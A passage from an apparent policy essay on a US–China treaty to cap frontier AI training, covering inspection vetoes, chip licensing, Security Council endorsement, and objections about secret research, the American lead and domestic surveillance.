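The veto that Baruch tried to remove from atomic control in 1946 also weakens the draft agreement. A surprise inspection needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The inspected country also has to approve the inspectors.

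Its rule for medium-sized training runs is better designed. No run could lawfully start until both American and Chinese inspectors had approved it in writing. A veto by either side would therefore protect the limit, as it did in the Iran snapback.

Scher and colleagues mention a stronger version, in which new chips would stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences, effectively building a snapback into the hardware. Engineers would first have to make chips that a government could not tamper with. Washington and Beijing would also have to give each other the power to shut down computers their economies depended on. Because of such dangers, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve before anyone acts. But if the accused country is one of those parties, it can again veto action against itself.

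As a last resort, the draft would let any member sabotage or attack an illegal project without a vote. The governing council would review the attack afterwards by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Members would promise not to treat a justified attack as a provocation. This arrangement might deter a small state, but between two nuclear powers the promise would do very little to prevent retaliation after an attack.

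Finke assumes, more realistically, that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The threat of resuming development would add to that pressure, as the threat of rearming did under the superpowers' missile treaties. But the threat would deter cheating only if the side making it had time to catch up.

### A pact first or the Council first

A cap would almost certainly have to begin as a pact between the United States and China, because they have most of the leading developers and fewer negotiators would have to agree. The draft agreement gives the Security Council only a very small role, in that members might appeal to it before taking forcible action. The superpowers likewise negotiated their arms treaties outside the Security Council.

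The Security Council could become useful once an AI pact had been negotiated elsewhere. It endorsed the plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons in 2013 and the Iran nuclear deal in 2015 after others had negotiated them. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it could order every UN member, including those that had never signed the pact, to report large chip clusters and keep advanced chips from states outside it. Russia, France and Britain could each veto such an order or demand something in return for letting it pass. A veto would leave the pact in force but make it harder to extend to other countries.

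A restriction on third parties could come before a pact between the major powers. A resolution against terrorists' use of AI, for example, would not need such a pact and could pass while the United States and China were still arguing about their own companies.

### Objections and replies

Secret research is probably the most serious objection to a cap. If one country stopped and another secretly continued on a few chips, the first might discover this too late. The need for large experiments makes this kind of cheating harder, but that obstacle will weaken if AI systems can do more with less computation. This seems a good reason to prefer a short, renewable cap to one meant to last for decades, and to start before such systems exist.

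Others would rather rely on an American lead. Scher and Thiergart accept that international limits might be unnecessary if export controls and very strong security kept frontier AI in the United States, where the US government could regulate it alone. That argument would be stronger if the lead had grown. Finke estimates it at about seven months, so a government that used it to pause for safety would have less than a year before a Chinese company caught up.

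A third criticism is that a system for tracking chips and researchers would give governments dangerous powers at home. Scher and colleagues admit the risk but consider it smaller than the risk of one company or government controlling superintelligence. Their answer persuades only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. For everybody else, the risk of domestic abuse is a strong reason to monitor only the largest data centres, as Baker and colleagues propose, and not individual researchers.

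Some people think governments will accept any of this only after a disaster. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of September 2001 led rivals to cooperate quickly. The break-ins of July 2026 were a much milder shock and were followed by an incident channel, not a limit on AI. A larger shock might produce more, but it might also convince each government that it needed to control the technology before the other did.

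A list of conditions may also make change look slower than it can be. In 1983, nobody listing the conditions for Soviet inspections would have expected the Soviet Union to offer access to its missile factories four years later. Although governments can't arrange for another leader like Gorbachev, they can pay engineers now to build and test an AI equivalent of the missile scanner.
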